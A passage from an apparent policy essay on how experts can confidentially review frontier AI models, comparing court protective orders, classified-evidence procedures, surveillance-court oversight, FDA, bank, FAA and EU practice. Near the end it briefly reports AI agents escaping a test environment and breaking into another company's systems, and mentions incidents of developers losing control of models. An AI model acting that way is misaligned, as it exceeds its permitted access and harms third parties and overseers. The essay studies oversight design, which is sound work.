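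Wenger's acceptance suggests that this has not yet ruled out every qualified expert, and a reviewer can make up for some of the lost skill by using several substitutes. If the excluded expert would catch a certain flaw 60 percent of the time and each substitute 40 percent, two substitutes working independently would catch it 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of the time. Two people who trained in the same laboratory would probably be less independent and so catch it less often.

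Temporarily restricting the expert's other work might also be an alternative to exclusion. The model order suggests that such limits may suit some cases, and an optional clause bars anyone who has seen highly confidential material from working on related patents until two years after the case ends. Zhao would have had to give up part of his research for the length of a lawsuit that began in 2023. A review of an AI model should take weeks, so an academic could more easily agree not to publish new attacks on that developer's models for a few months.

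### 170,000 lines of DNA software

The New Jersey judges who recounted the history of FST were deciding what Corey Pickett's lawyers could see. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. The DNA on a revolver was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable they are if an unrelated person did. The ratio depends on modelling assumptions, so it has no true value to check it against, whereas a laboratory can check a breath test against a blood test. The claim that an AI model is below a danger threshold is similarly hard to check.

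Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder. Perlin answered that it had about 170,000 lines, which would take someone reading ten lines an hour about eight and a half years. He thought the code was irrelevant to the case and that more than thirty validation studies and publications were enough.

Cybergenetics did offer to let the defence's expert read the code on a standalone computer while a company representative supervised and a camera recorded. He could take only handwritten notes, which he would have to surrender. He would automatically owe $1,000,000 for any breach. The terms excluded anyone who developed competing software or had a commercial, research or employment interest in it. The company later dropped some conditions, including the surrender of notes, but kept the automatic penalty and still allowed only handwritten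 notes.

The expert, a systems engineer named Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two competing programs, FST and STRmix. He objected that he could not compile or run the program, and that a ban on email would stop him from consulting biologists and statisticians. He also doubted that any expert would accept the liability. But the trial judge sided with the State.

The Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code of such novel software, and to records of its design, testing, bugs and changes, under a protective order. To decide whether the need is real, a judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how an order could protect the company, and anything unusual about the case. The court left the details of the order to the trial judge but criticised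 the company's terms. By comparison, the Northern District of California's model protective order has no financial penalty and lets reviewers print extracts. The judges thought Perlin's own estimate showed that merely looking at the code would not be a meaningful review.

The defence had proposed its own order, which excluded developers of competing software and anyone with a commercial or employment interest in such software, but did not mention research interests. The court called these protections reasonable. An academic like Zhao would have a better chance of being admitted under that order than under Cybergenetics' terms, although he might still count as a developer.

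Eighteen other courts had refused to order an independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges thought those courts had relied too heavily on one another's decisions, on Perlin's testimony, and on studies that did not examine the code. Seven of the 36 validation studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six.

The judges' account of STRmix is less reliable. They first cited its errors as ones that forced disclosure had revealed, then conceded that testing had detected them before anyone found them by reading the code. STRmix (2021) complained that some of the briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the opinion relied on incorrect information. These complaints weaken the claim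 that only examining the code can find serious errors. They do not weaken the example of FST, where reviewers found a step in the code that the studies had missed. An opponent's expert needs to be able to run the program as well as read its code, as Adams had asked to do.

### When nobody is on the other side

Pickett had a strong reason to find fault with TrueAllele, lawyers to press his objections, and a judge who could exclude the evidence. The developer of the invented model faces no such opponent.

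The reviewer could appoint a critic to argue that the model is over the threshold. The critic would see the full file and a working copy of the model, and the developer would answer each objection in writing. The consultant in Brown Bag is a partial precedent, an outsider who reads secret documents for people who may not see them and advises on what to request.

But Brown Bag wanted to win, whereas an appointed critic gets paid whether or not they find flaws. Part of the fee could depend on the number of flaws that the neutral biologist confirms. The reviewer should pay only for flaws that could change a conclusion, to avoid thousands of complaints about programming style like those in the New Jersey breath-test case. The reviewer or a public agency should choose the critic, since a developer would have little reason to rehire one who found many flaws.

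The model order's rules for naming experts would work with few changes. A critic would disclose five years of funding. The developer would have 14 days to object and would have to prove its case to someone independent. Former employees of competitors should be eligible if they no longer advise a competitor. A judge may not hear an objection for three weeks, so the reviewer should settle the list of critics before the developer submits a model.

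A protective order is better suited to trade secrets than to the biology in the file. People who break one risk contempt charges, professional discipline or civil penalties, but a court can impose these only after the secret is out. These penalties may deter someone from selling source code to a competitor, but they wouldn't undo the harm if a critic accidentally revealed which laboratory steps the model helps with.

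## Keeping review among people with security clearance

Before granting a security clearance, a government investigates a person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Anyone who then leaks classified information can go to prison. Screening and the threat of prison protect facts that would immediately help an attacker, such as the laboratory steps in the 400 pages, better than an agreement backed by civil penalties.

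The state also has knowledge that a civilian reviewer cannot get elsewhere. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to make a biological weapon and where they failed, while the biologist in the invented review has to work this out from published research. Some government scientists know things about weapons that they are allowed to explain only to people with a clearance. Restricting a review to cleared people can therefore narrow the expertise gap as well as protect the secret.

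When only people with security clearance can do the review, few people can notice a mistake, and the government decides who they are. US criminal courts have had to deal with this problem because a defendant needs a lawyer who does not work for the government.

### How a criminal court handles classified evidence

Before 1980, a defendant who had worked in intelligence could threaten to reveal secrets at trial, and prosecutors sometimes dropped the case. The Classified Information Procedures Act, passed that year, lets a judge decide before trial which classified information can be disclosed.

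The defendant must first notify the court and the prosecution of what classified information the defence expects to reveal. A judge can exclude information that the defendant failed to mention.

The government can then ask for a hearing on whether the information is relevant and admissible. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* explains that the hearing takes place in private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one could disclose secrets. The defence still takes part, and the government must tell the defendant beforehand what information is at issue, though only in generic terms if the defendant has not already seen it. The judge must give written reasons for the ruling on each item and, if an item stays secret, seal and keep the record.

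If the judge rules that an item can be disclosed, the government may propose a substitute under the Act, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the item would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the judge rejects it, the Attorney General can still refuse disclosure, but the judge can then dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty, such as excluding a witness's testimony.

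A Justice Department security officer helps the court and both sides obtain clearances and handle classified documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants*, a judge can limit disclosure to defence team members with adequate clearances. A lawyer may therefore read evidence that the client is not allowed to see.

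Substitution would suit the 400 pages, because the developer could replace the names of the laboratory steps with letters and the reviewer could still count how often the model got each one right. But it takes expertise to judge whether a summary is a fair replacement. If the developer wrote that the model usually failed at step C, a biologist would ask whether an amateur could easily correct the failure, but a judge might not. A cleared defence lawyer can raise such a point at the hearing. When the government first hands over evidence, however, the Act lets it propose summaries to the judge alone, and the defence never sees the originals, so a misleading summary could easily go unnoticed.

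### British lawyers for people who may not see the evidence

In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended secret hearings to ordinary civil cases, such as a claim that the intelligence services were complicit in torture. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, describes the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). The government usually starts it by asking the judge for a declaration. The judge can grant it only if satisfied that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that a declaration would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The government can then ask to show its sensitive evidence only to the judge and a special advocate.

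A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who represents the interests of a person excluded from secret hearings. The advocate can talk freely to that person before receiving the secret material, but needs permission to do so afterwards. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that more of the material should be public and cross-examines the government's witnesses. Courts often treat those witnesses as experts, which some advocates say makes their evidence hard to challenge.

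The rules allow special advocates to call another expert, but the advocates told Ouseley that this power was "largely illusory" and that they had used it in only one case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that the 33 advocates behind the submission had between them taken part in every case under the Act, so they were well placed to know. There were 54 applications for a declaration in the five years that Ouseley reviewed. Comparing one use with 54 applications somewhat exaggerates the problem, because all but one of the damages claims settled. Even so, an expert needs both a clearance and knowledge of the field, and many of the people who have both probably work for the government.

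Ouseley recorded the complaint but recommended nothing about it. The advocates also wanted to be able to instruct experts for the open part of a case, but he thought they should leave this to the claimant's ordinary lawyers. However, an expert in the open hearing cannot correct a mistake in documents seen only in the closed hearing.

Checks made before an appointment may reduce expertise further. The government looks at whether an advocate has learned something in an earlier secret case that they might accidentally reveal to the new client. As with Zhao's exclusion from the image-generator case, the knowledge that makes someone useful can also keep them out. The advocates called the results inconsistent, even capricious. Ouseley accepted that such checks were reasonable but wanted published guidance, brief reasons and a quick review. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review*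 (2021), the government had also argued that lawyers should not ask for a particular advocate. Ouseley disagreed, because a claimant has good reason to want someone with recent experience of the subject.

His 20 recommendations were mostly about procedure. He said advocates should be able to plead new grounds they find in the secret material, and to attend settlement talks. He also said they needed a searchable database of points of law from closed judgments. At the time they relied on a library of paper copies in a London court building and on people's memories of earlier cases.

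The government argues that the alternative to the system is worse. If it could not use secret evidence, it might have to pay to settle a false claim, and a judge would never rule on a true one. The UK Government's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024) adds that the procedure helps judges hold the executive to account. The government agreed to propose a rule on new grounds, offered more training, and promised databases of summaries and full judgments. It refused to let the advocates into settlement talks, which it said usually concern only open matters and take place in insecure locations. Ouseley had recommended nothing about experts, so the government did not have to answer the complaint about them.

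The response came 18 months after his report. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that a month before the response, 25 special advocates, most of those then practising, had told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new cases. McCullough, a leading special advocate, wrote in *Washed-up* (2024) of his "profound disappointment" with the response. A system that depends on a few dozen cleared people can stop working if they refuse to take part.

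A recent case shows that secrecy can exclude even a party with great technical knowledge. Apple and several campaigners are challenging the British government's power to order a company to maintain technical capabilities for surveillance. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges hearing the case, ruled in November on how much of it must stay secret. They had held one hearing in public, another with Apple but without the campaigners, and a third without either. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. This arrangement works well for a dispute about secrecy, which is largely a legal question. If the closed hearing had concerned how Apple's encryption works, the tribunal would have lost the party best able to correct its mistakes. The judges gave the substance of their reasoning in a public judgment and put only further details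 in two secret ones. A reviewer of frontier AI could divide its findings in the same way.

### What the surveillance court did not know

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best evidence of what happens when a secret reviewer knows less about technology than the agency it supervises. Congress created it in 1978 to approve intelligence surveillance in the United States. Its members are federal judges who also hear ordinary cases. Until 2015 they usually heard only from the government, and they published very little.

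In 2006 the court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records listed numbers and times but not what people said. Analysts could search them only for a number that they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The NSA also kept an alert list of numbers, which a computer compared with each day's new records. The NSA told the court that every number on the list met this standard, but in January 2009 only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers did.

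In an order of 2 March 2009, Judge Reggie Walton found that the court had misunderstood the system from the start because the government had repeatedly described it inaccurately. The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the court's limits applied only to records already in the archive, not to new ones as they arrived. Walton did not find this a credible reading of his court's orders. The agency's director also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

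Justice Department lawyers discovered the error in January 2009, when they attended an NSA briefing and asked about the alert list. They reported it to the court within about a week. These lawyers were not engineers, so a better-informed judge might have found the problem earlier by asking how the list worked. But even an expert judge who only read the agency's reports would have read a false description. Walton made the NSA seek approval for individual searches, except in emergencies, and a wider review of the system then found more violations.

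In the second episode, the NSA took messages from major internet cables. The court had approved this on the understanding that the agency collected messages to, from or about its foreign targets. In May 2011 the government disclosed that the agency's equipment often captured a whole bundle of messages, such as the contents of an email inbox on a screen, if one of them mentioned a target. The others could include private messages between Americans.

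Judge John Bates wanted to know how often this happened. NSA staff examined by hand a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million the agency had collected over six months. From this, Bates concluded in October 2011 that the NSA was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year that contained at least one purely domestic message. After further questions from the court, the NSA estimated that it might also be collecting up to 46,000 single domestic messages a year. Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both the surveillance law and the Constitution. The NSA tightened the rules, and he approved the new version the following month.

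If there were 2,000 such bundles a year, about one transaction in 13,000 contained a domestic message. A sample of 1,000 transactions would have had only a 7 percent chance of including one, while a sample of 50,440 had a 98 percent chance. The same arithmetic applies to the logs in the invented file. A reviewer who reads a few hundred conversations will probably miss behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand, but can demand a larger random sample without being a biologist.

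The government reported its own mistake in both episodes, which suggests that its internal checks had some value. But each mistake had lasted more than two years, and the court could not know about mistakes that the agency never noticed or reported. Walton told the Washington Post in 2013 that the court had to rely on the government to give it accurate information and could not investigate violations itself. The public could read the two rulings only that year, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programmes.

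### Outside advisers for secret reviewers

Congress responded with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. The court's senior judges must name at least five outsiders who can obtain a clearance and know about privacy, intelligence or communications technology. When a case raises a new or significant question of law, the judge must appoint one of them as an adviser or explain in a finding why this is not appropriate. The judge may also appoint an adviser in any other case, including to get technical help. The government must consider whether it can declassify each significant ruling.

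The advisers have had some success. In 2018 they argued that the FBI kept inadequate records when it searched intercepted messages for information about Americans. Judge James Boasberg agreed, an appeals court upheld his ruling on the records, and the FBI had to change its procedures.

However, judges have to appoint an adviser when the law is new, not when the technology is difficult. In 2006 nobody told the judges that the alert list was a problem, so they might have seen no reason to ask an adviser about it. The judge also decides which documents are relevant enough for the adviser to see. In 2017 Judge Rosemary Collyer described how NSA analysts had searched the internet messages for information about Americans, which broke the rules that followed Bates's ruling. The court had again learned of the problem from the government, and she criticised the agency's lack of candour in not mentioning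 it sooner. An adviser can improve the argument about facts the court already has, but has no power to search the agency's systems for others.

Britain's Technology Advisory Panel is a standing group of technical experts who advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees surveillance. David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed the intelligence agencies' bulk surveillance powers in 2016, recommended the panel, and Parliament created it later that year. Its members explain how changes in technology affect surveillance powers and how agencies could use those powers with less intrusion on privacy. The panel must give advice when the commissioner asks and can also raise subjects on its own initiative.

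This design helps a judge who does not know what to ask. It also avoids the delay the Google committee faced, since the experts already have access when a new question arises. But the commissioner appoints the members, and the panel mainly advises on technology rather than auditing particular systems. The panel might have told a judge that alert lists exist, but someone would still have had to count the numbers on this list.

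### US government review of unreleased models

The United States now has a secret review of AI models. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the NSA to design a framework for examining powerful models before release. Developers are to give the government access for up to 30 days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order says that this is not a licensing requirement. The NSA's director decides which models the review covers.

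*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the framework's purpose as testing hacking ability. The NSA is a strong choice for this because it employs people who break into computer systems and know which weaknesses other countries exploit. It has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could teach biology to an amateur.

The administration finished the framework around its deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption for open models after a White House meeting with large technology companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*,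 noted that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, and that left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

De Mooy accepts that governments can reasonably review such models and keep some technical details secret. But she points out that US export controls have for decades combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so a company could tell whether the rules applied to it without learning how the government tested anything. She thinks the AI framework could likewise publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the possible outcomes, and yearly figures on how many models the government examined and for how long, none of which would help an attacker much.

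The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. The Commerce Secretary had invited those advisers six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems.

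In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned within months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its test reports. Critics feared that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on the risks and would ensure continued US leadership in the technology.

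Better coordination is a reasonable aim, since the NSA knows about hacking and CAISSI has experience testing models. Closer ties to the White House could also help a small centre get evidence from developers. But if the White House manages both the testers and the policy that depends on their results, a tester who thinks a model is unsafe needs someone outside that chain to tell. The surveillance court learned of the NSA's mistakes because lawyers in another department had a duty to tell an independent judge. An inspector general or Congress could receive testers' reports, since either could handle classified findings without making them public. De Mooy proposes a duty to notify one of them, but only when the reviewing authority fails to report as it should.

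## Filing confidentially with an expert regulator

A court's expert usually works on one case and then leaves, taking most of what they learned with them. A permanent regulator reads the filings of every company in an industry, year after year. It can refuse permission to sell a product until it gets the evidence it wants, and the law lets it keep trade secrets confidential.

An expert regulator's greatest advantage may be its memory of earlier filings. Suppose that one safety file in ten leaves out the results for the version of the model without refusal training. An agency that has read 20 unrelated files has an 88 percent chance of having come across this omission at least once, compared with 10 percent for someone who has read a single file. Once the agency recognises the omission, it can add it to a checklist, so its later reviewers can learn from corrections that the public never sees.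 Staff who hold files from two developers can also ask why only one developer ran a certain test.

This argument assumes that the agency examines the evidence itself and keeps people who can understand it.

### Secret files at the US drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets both conditions better than most agencies. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must get FDA approval by proving that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA employs physicians, chemists and statisticians, who often reanalyse the raw data from clinical trials instead of relying on the company's summary.

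A drug maker often buys ingredients from a supplier that will not reveal how it makes them. The supplier can describe the process in a drug master file, which it sends to the FDA but not to the drug maker. It then gives the drug maker a letter that lets the FDA consult the file when it reviews the drug. If the reviewers find a problem, they explain it to the supplier and tell the drug maker only that a problem exists. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on a frontier model could likewise refer a regulator to the developer's confidential safety file without seeing the file itself.

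The FDA neither approves nor rejects a master file, and it examines the technical content only when an application relies on it. The existence of a file is therefore no evidence of its quality. AI developers could easily lead the public to think otherwise by announcing that they had filed their safety evidence with the government.

The FDA's staff can seek outside advice from an advisory committee of specialists. Federal rules divide a committee's meeting into up to four parts: a public hearing, an open discussion, a closed presentation of data and closed deliberations. The FDA can close a session to protect trade secrets, but much of the debate is usually public.

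The FDA does not have to follow its advisers' advice. In November 2020 it asked 11 advisers whether one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked against Alzheimer's disease, given that a second trial had failed. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer was also unconvinced. Seven months later the FDA approved the drug under a different rule, which accepts a change in a biological marker if it is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and three advisers resigned. Outsiders could criticise the decision because the vote and the briefing papers were public. An AI regulator that consults a committee in private should at least publish the questions it asked and the votes.

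### Bank examiners and effective challenge

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, stations examiners inside the largest ones. Anthropic has compared its admission of staff from the evaluator METR to this arrangement. Bank examiners can see almost any record. Their reports and ratings are confidential supervisory information. This information belongs to the regulator, and a bank may not publish it without permission. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from quoting only the favourable sentences of a confidential review.

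Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how much they could lose on loans. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published guidance on checking such models, known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, this depends on three things:

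- incentives, which are stronger when the challengers are separate from the people who built the model and when pay rewards good criticism;
- competence, meaning the technical knowledge and modelling skill to criticise the work;
- influence, meaning enough authority and standing to make others act on the criticism.

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring risk in one of its trading units. The bank later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers where its designer had meant to divide by their average. This probably halved the estimated volatility. The mistake made the unit's positions look safer than they were, though it did not cause the unit's losses, which exceeded $6 billion.

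The bigger problem at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was supervisors' lack of influence over the bank. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not fully recognized the bank's weaknesses and had not made it promptly fix the ones they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times the average for its peers. Depositors could not know this, because the findings were confidential.

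Regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing rapidly. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on how banks use them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, banks have to resolve many of their concerns about AI themselves. The 2011 standard still describes well what a reviewer needs, but even regulators with long experience of checking models have not yet said how to apply it to frontier AI.

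### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified Boeing's airliners for decades when it approved the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported on the certification. It found that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments, and none of the certification documents evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without consistently updating the safety assessments. The team thought that if FAA specialists had known the details,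 they would probably have demanded a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, which might have exposed the danger.

The FAA had also delegated much of the work. US law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to make certification decisions on its behalf, and about 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the unit that did so. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The review concluded that the FAA could not independently judge whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate, because it knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in certifying it. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

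Delegation can make sense for familiar parts of an aircraft, where the manufacturer knows more and the risks are well understood. But a regulator has to know which parts are new and dangerous before it can decide what is safe to delegate, and the FAA got much of this information from Boeing. The reviewer of the 400 pages has the same problem, because the developer chose what to include. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a single, complete description of each safeguard, with a new version after every significant change. It should not delegate approval of a safeguard that its own staff have never examined.

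### Nine years of reading Huawei's code

British reviewers of Huawei's telecoms equipment had much better access. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei owned it and paid for it, but its staff held British security clearances and could read the company's source code. From 2014 a board supervised the centre, with a senior British cyber-security official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year.

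In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the national security risks from Huawei's equipment. It again gave only limited assurance in its 2019 report. Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier, and the centre had found further serious ones.

Many of the problems came from poor engineering. The software for one mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies of 14 versions. Each time someone found a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers would have had to find and fix every affected copy. The software also contained more than 5,600 calls to functions that copy data in memory. About 11 percent were to unsafe versions, which can let an attacker overwrite other data. The British authorities did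 not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

The reviewers also could not be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Engineers check this by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the installed software, but Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same result twice.

The centre was a partial success. Its staff found serious flaws that Huawei had missed or left in place, and the board did not claim more certainty than the evidence allowed, even though Huawei was paying for the work. But even skilled people with years of access could not vouch for software this disorderly. A frontier model is similarly hard to vouch for, because nobody can read its weights the way an engineer reads code.

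The test for matching code would be easier to pass with an AI model. A developer could give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The regulator could later compare it with the fingerprint of the released model. A match would not prove that the filters and instructions around the model were the same.

### The EU's evaluators

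The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body power to examine frontier models. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer has complied with the Act when the office lacks the information to tell. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and fine a developer that refuses access.

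*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for source code, weights, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators try. If the Commission later proposes a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file under confidentiality terms.

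*Article 78*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing the risk and using their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this favours companies, which can often obstruct access just by asserting confidentiality, while the regulator must meet a high standard that the Act doesn't define. The July regulation weakens that objection for frontier models, because it expressly provides for access to the most secret material. The necessity requirement is still a problem for a regulator that lacks expertise, because it may not know which data matter until it has seen them.

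Under *Article 68*, members of the EU's scientific panel must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of developers, and be able to work diligently and accurately. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must meet the same conditions.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, mostly academics, who serve two-year terms. Their fields include testing models' capabilities, hacking and measuring computing power. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The law requires expertise in AI and does not mention biology, but the panel includes biosecurity specialists such as Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu. The Commission would be wise to appoint one of them to examine a file like the 400 pages.

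Experts do not have to pass a test, and the rules for dismissing them have a gap. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect secrets, or if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the conditions, which include competence. But the developer has no reason to complain about mistakes in its favour, so the Commission should be able to dismiss an incompetent expert on its own initiative.

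Developers also hire outside evaluators themselves under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June the AI Office was still asking for opinions on what qualifications these evaluators should have.

### California's confidential reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff who need to know may see reports on internal use.

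SB 53 sets no qualifications for the people who read these summaries, and does not require the developer to attach the tests behind them. The office must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but it need not review the summaries. Its reporting portal is on the website of the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That centre may have staff who can judge a report about hacking, but a report about biology would need a different reviewer.

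Summaries that no qualified person reads cannot prevent an accident, but they still have some value. A developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a penalty unless it acted reasonably and in good faith, and investigators can consult the filings after an accident.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, must be reported only if it results in death or bodily injury. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that California did not require a report of one serious case, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

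### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill before Congress, would require more of reviewers. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and override state laws on the same subjects, including much of SB 53. Loss of control of a model would have to be reported within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to two House committees on 23 July. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in September, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that OpenAI supports it.

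Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check that they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The experience requirement is a low bar, since a firm could meet it by having hired such experts before, whether or not they were any good.

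The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. Organisations applying for a licence would have to describe their methods, their staff's technical qualifications and how they would keep up with new technology. A verifier could subcontract work to specialists but would remain responsible for it.

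The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it had failed to identify inadequate safeguards in models it verified. The second ground would give verifiers something like the track record that Goldman's novice looks for, but some failures may be discovered only after a disaster. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it would remove one of the protections against careless work that Dulleck and Kerschbamer identified.

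A developer could forbid the yearly auditor to take notes or copies, but any restrictions it placed on a verifier would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The public would get a redacted version of each report. The Under Secretary could read the full version of a verifier's report, and could review a redaction if a federal or state official called it too broad.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every confidential report from a developer, but it doesn't require the Under Secretary or the staff to have any technical qualification. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, but not on the safety reports. The Commerce Secretary could, without the Under Secretary's agreement, order a developer to stop using a dangerous model. Congress could fix much of this by letting the panels read the reports and requiring the Under Secretary to answer their objections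 in writing.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, proposed another design in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). He recommends a US body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

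Hassabis proposes a reviewing body with leading independent technical experts on its board. Most of its money would come from industry, to pay for first-rate staff and large-scale tests, which could spare it the tight budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre. The body would at first write tests in consultation with developers, and later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. However, Hassabis does not say how anyone would check that the staff were good enough, and the companies would be paying the people who decide whether their models can go on sale.

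The federal supervisor might also be unable to tell whether a test is too easy. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) relays a report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the proposed body, as it does FINRA. The SEC has long supervised a self-regulating industry, but its expertise is in financial markets. It would have to hire its own scientists to spot flaws in a test of biological knowledge.

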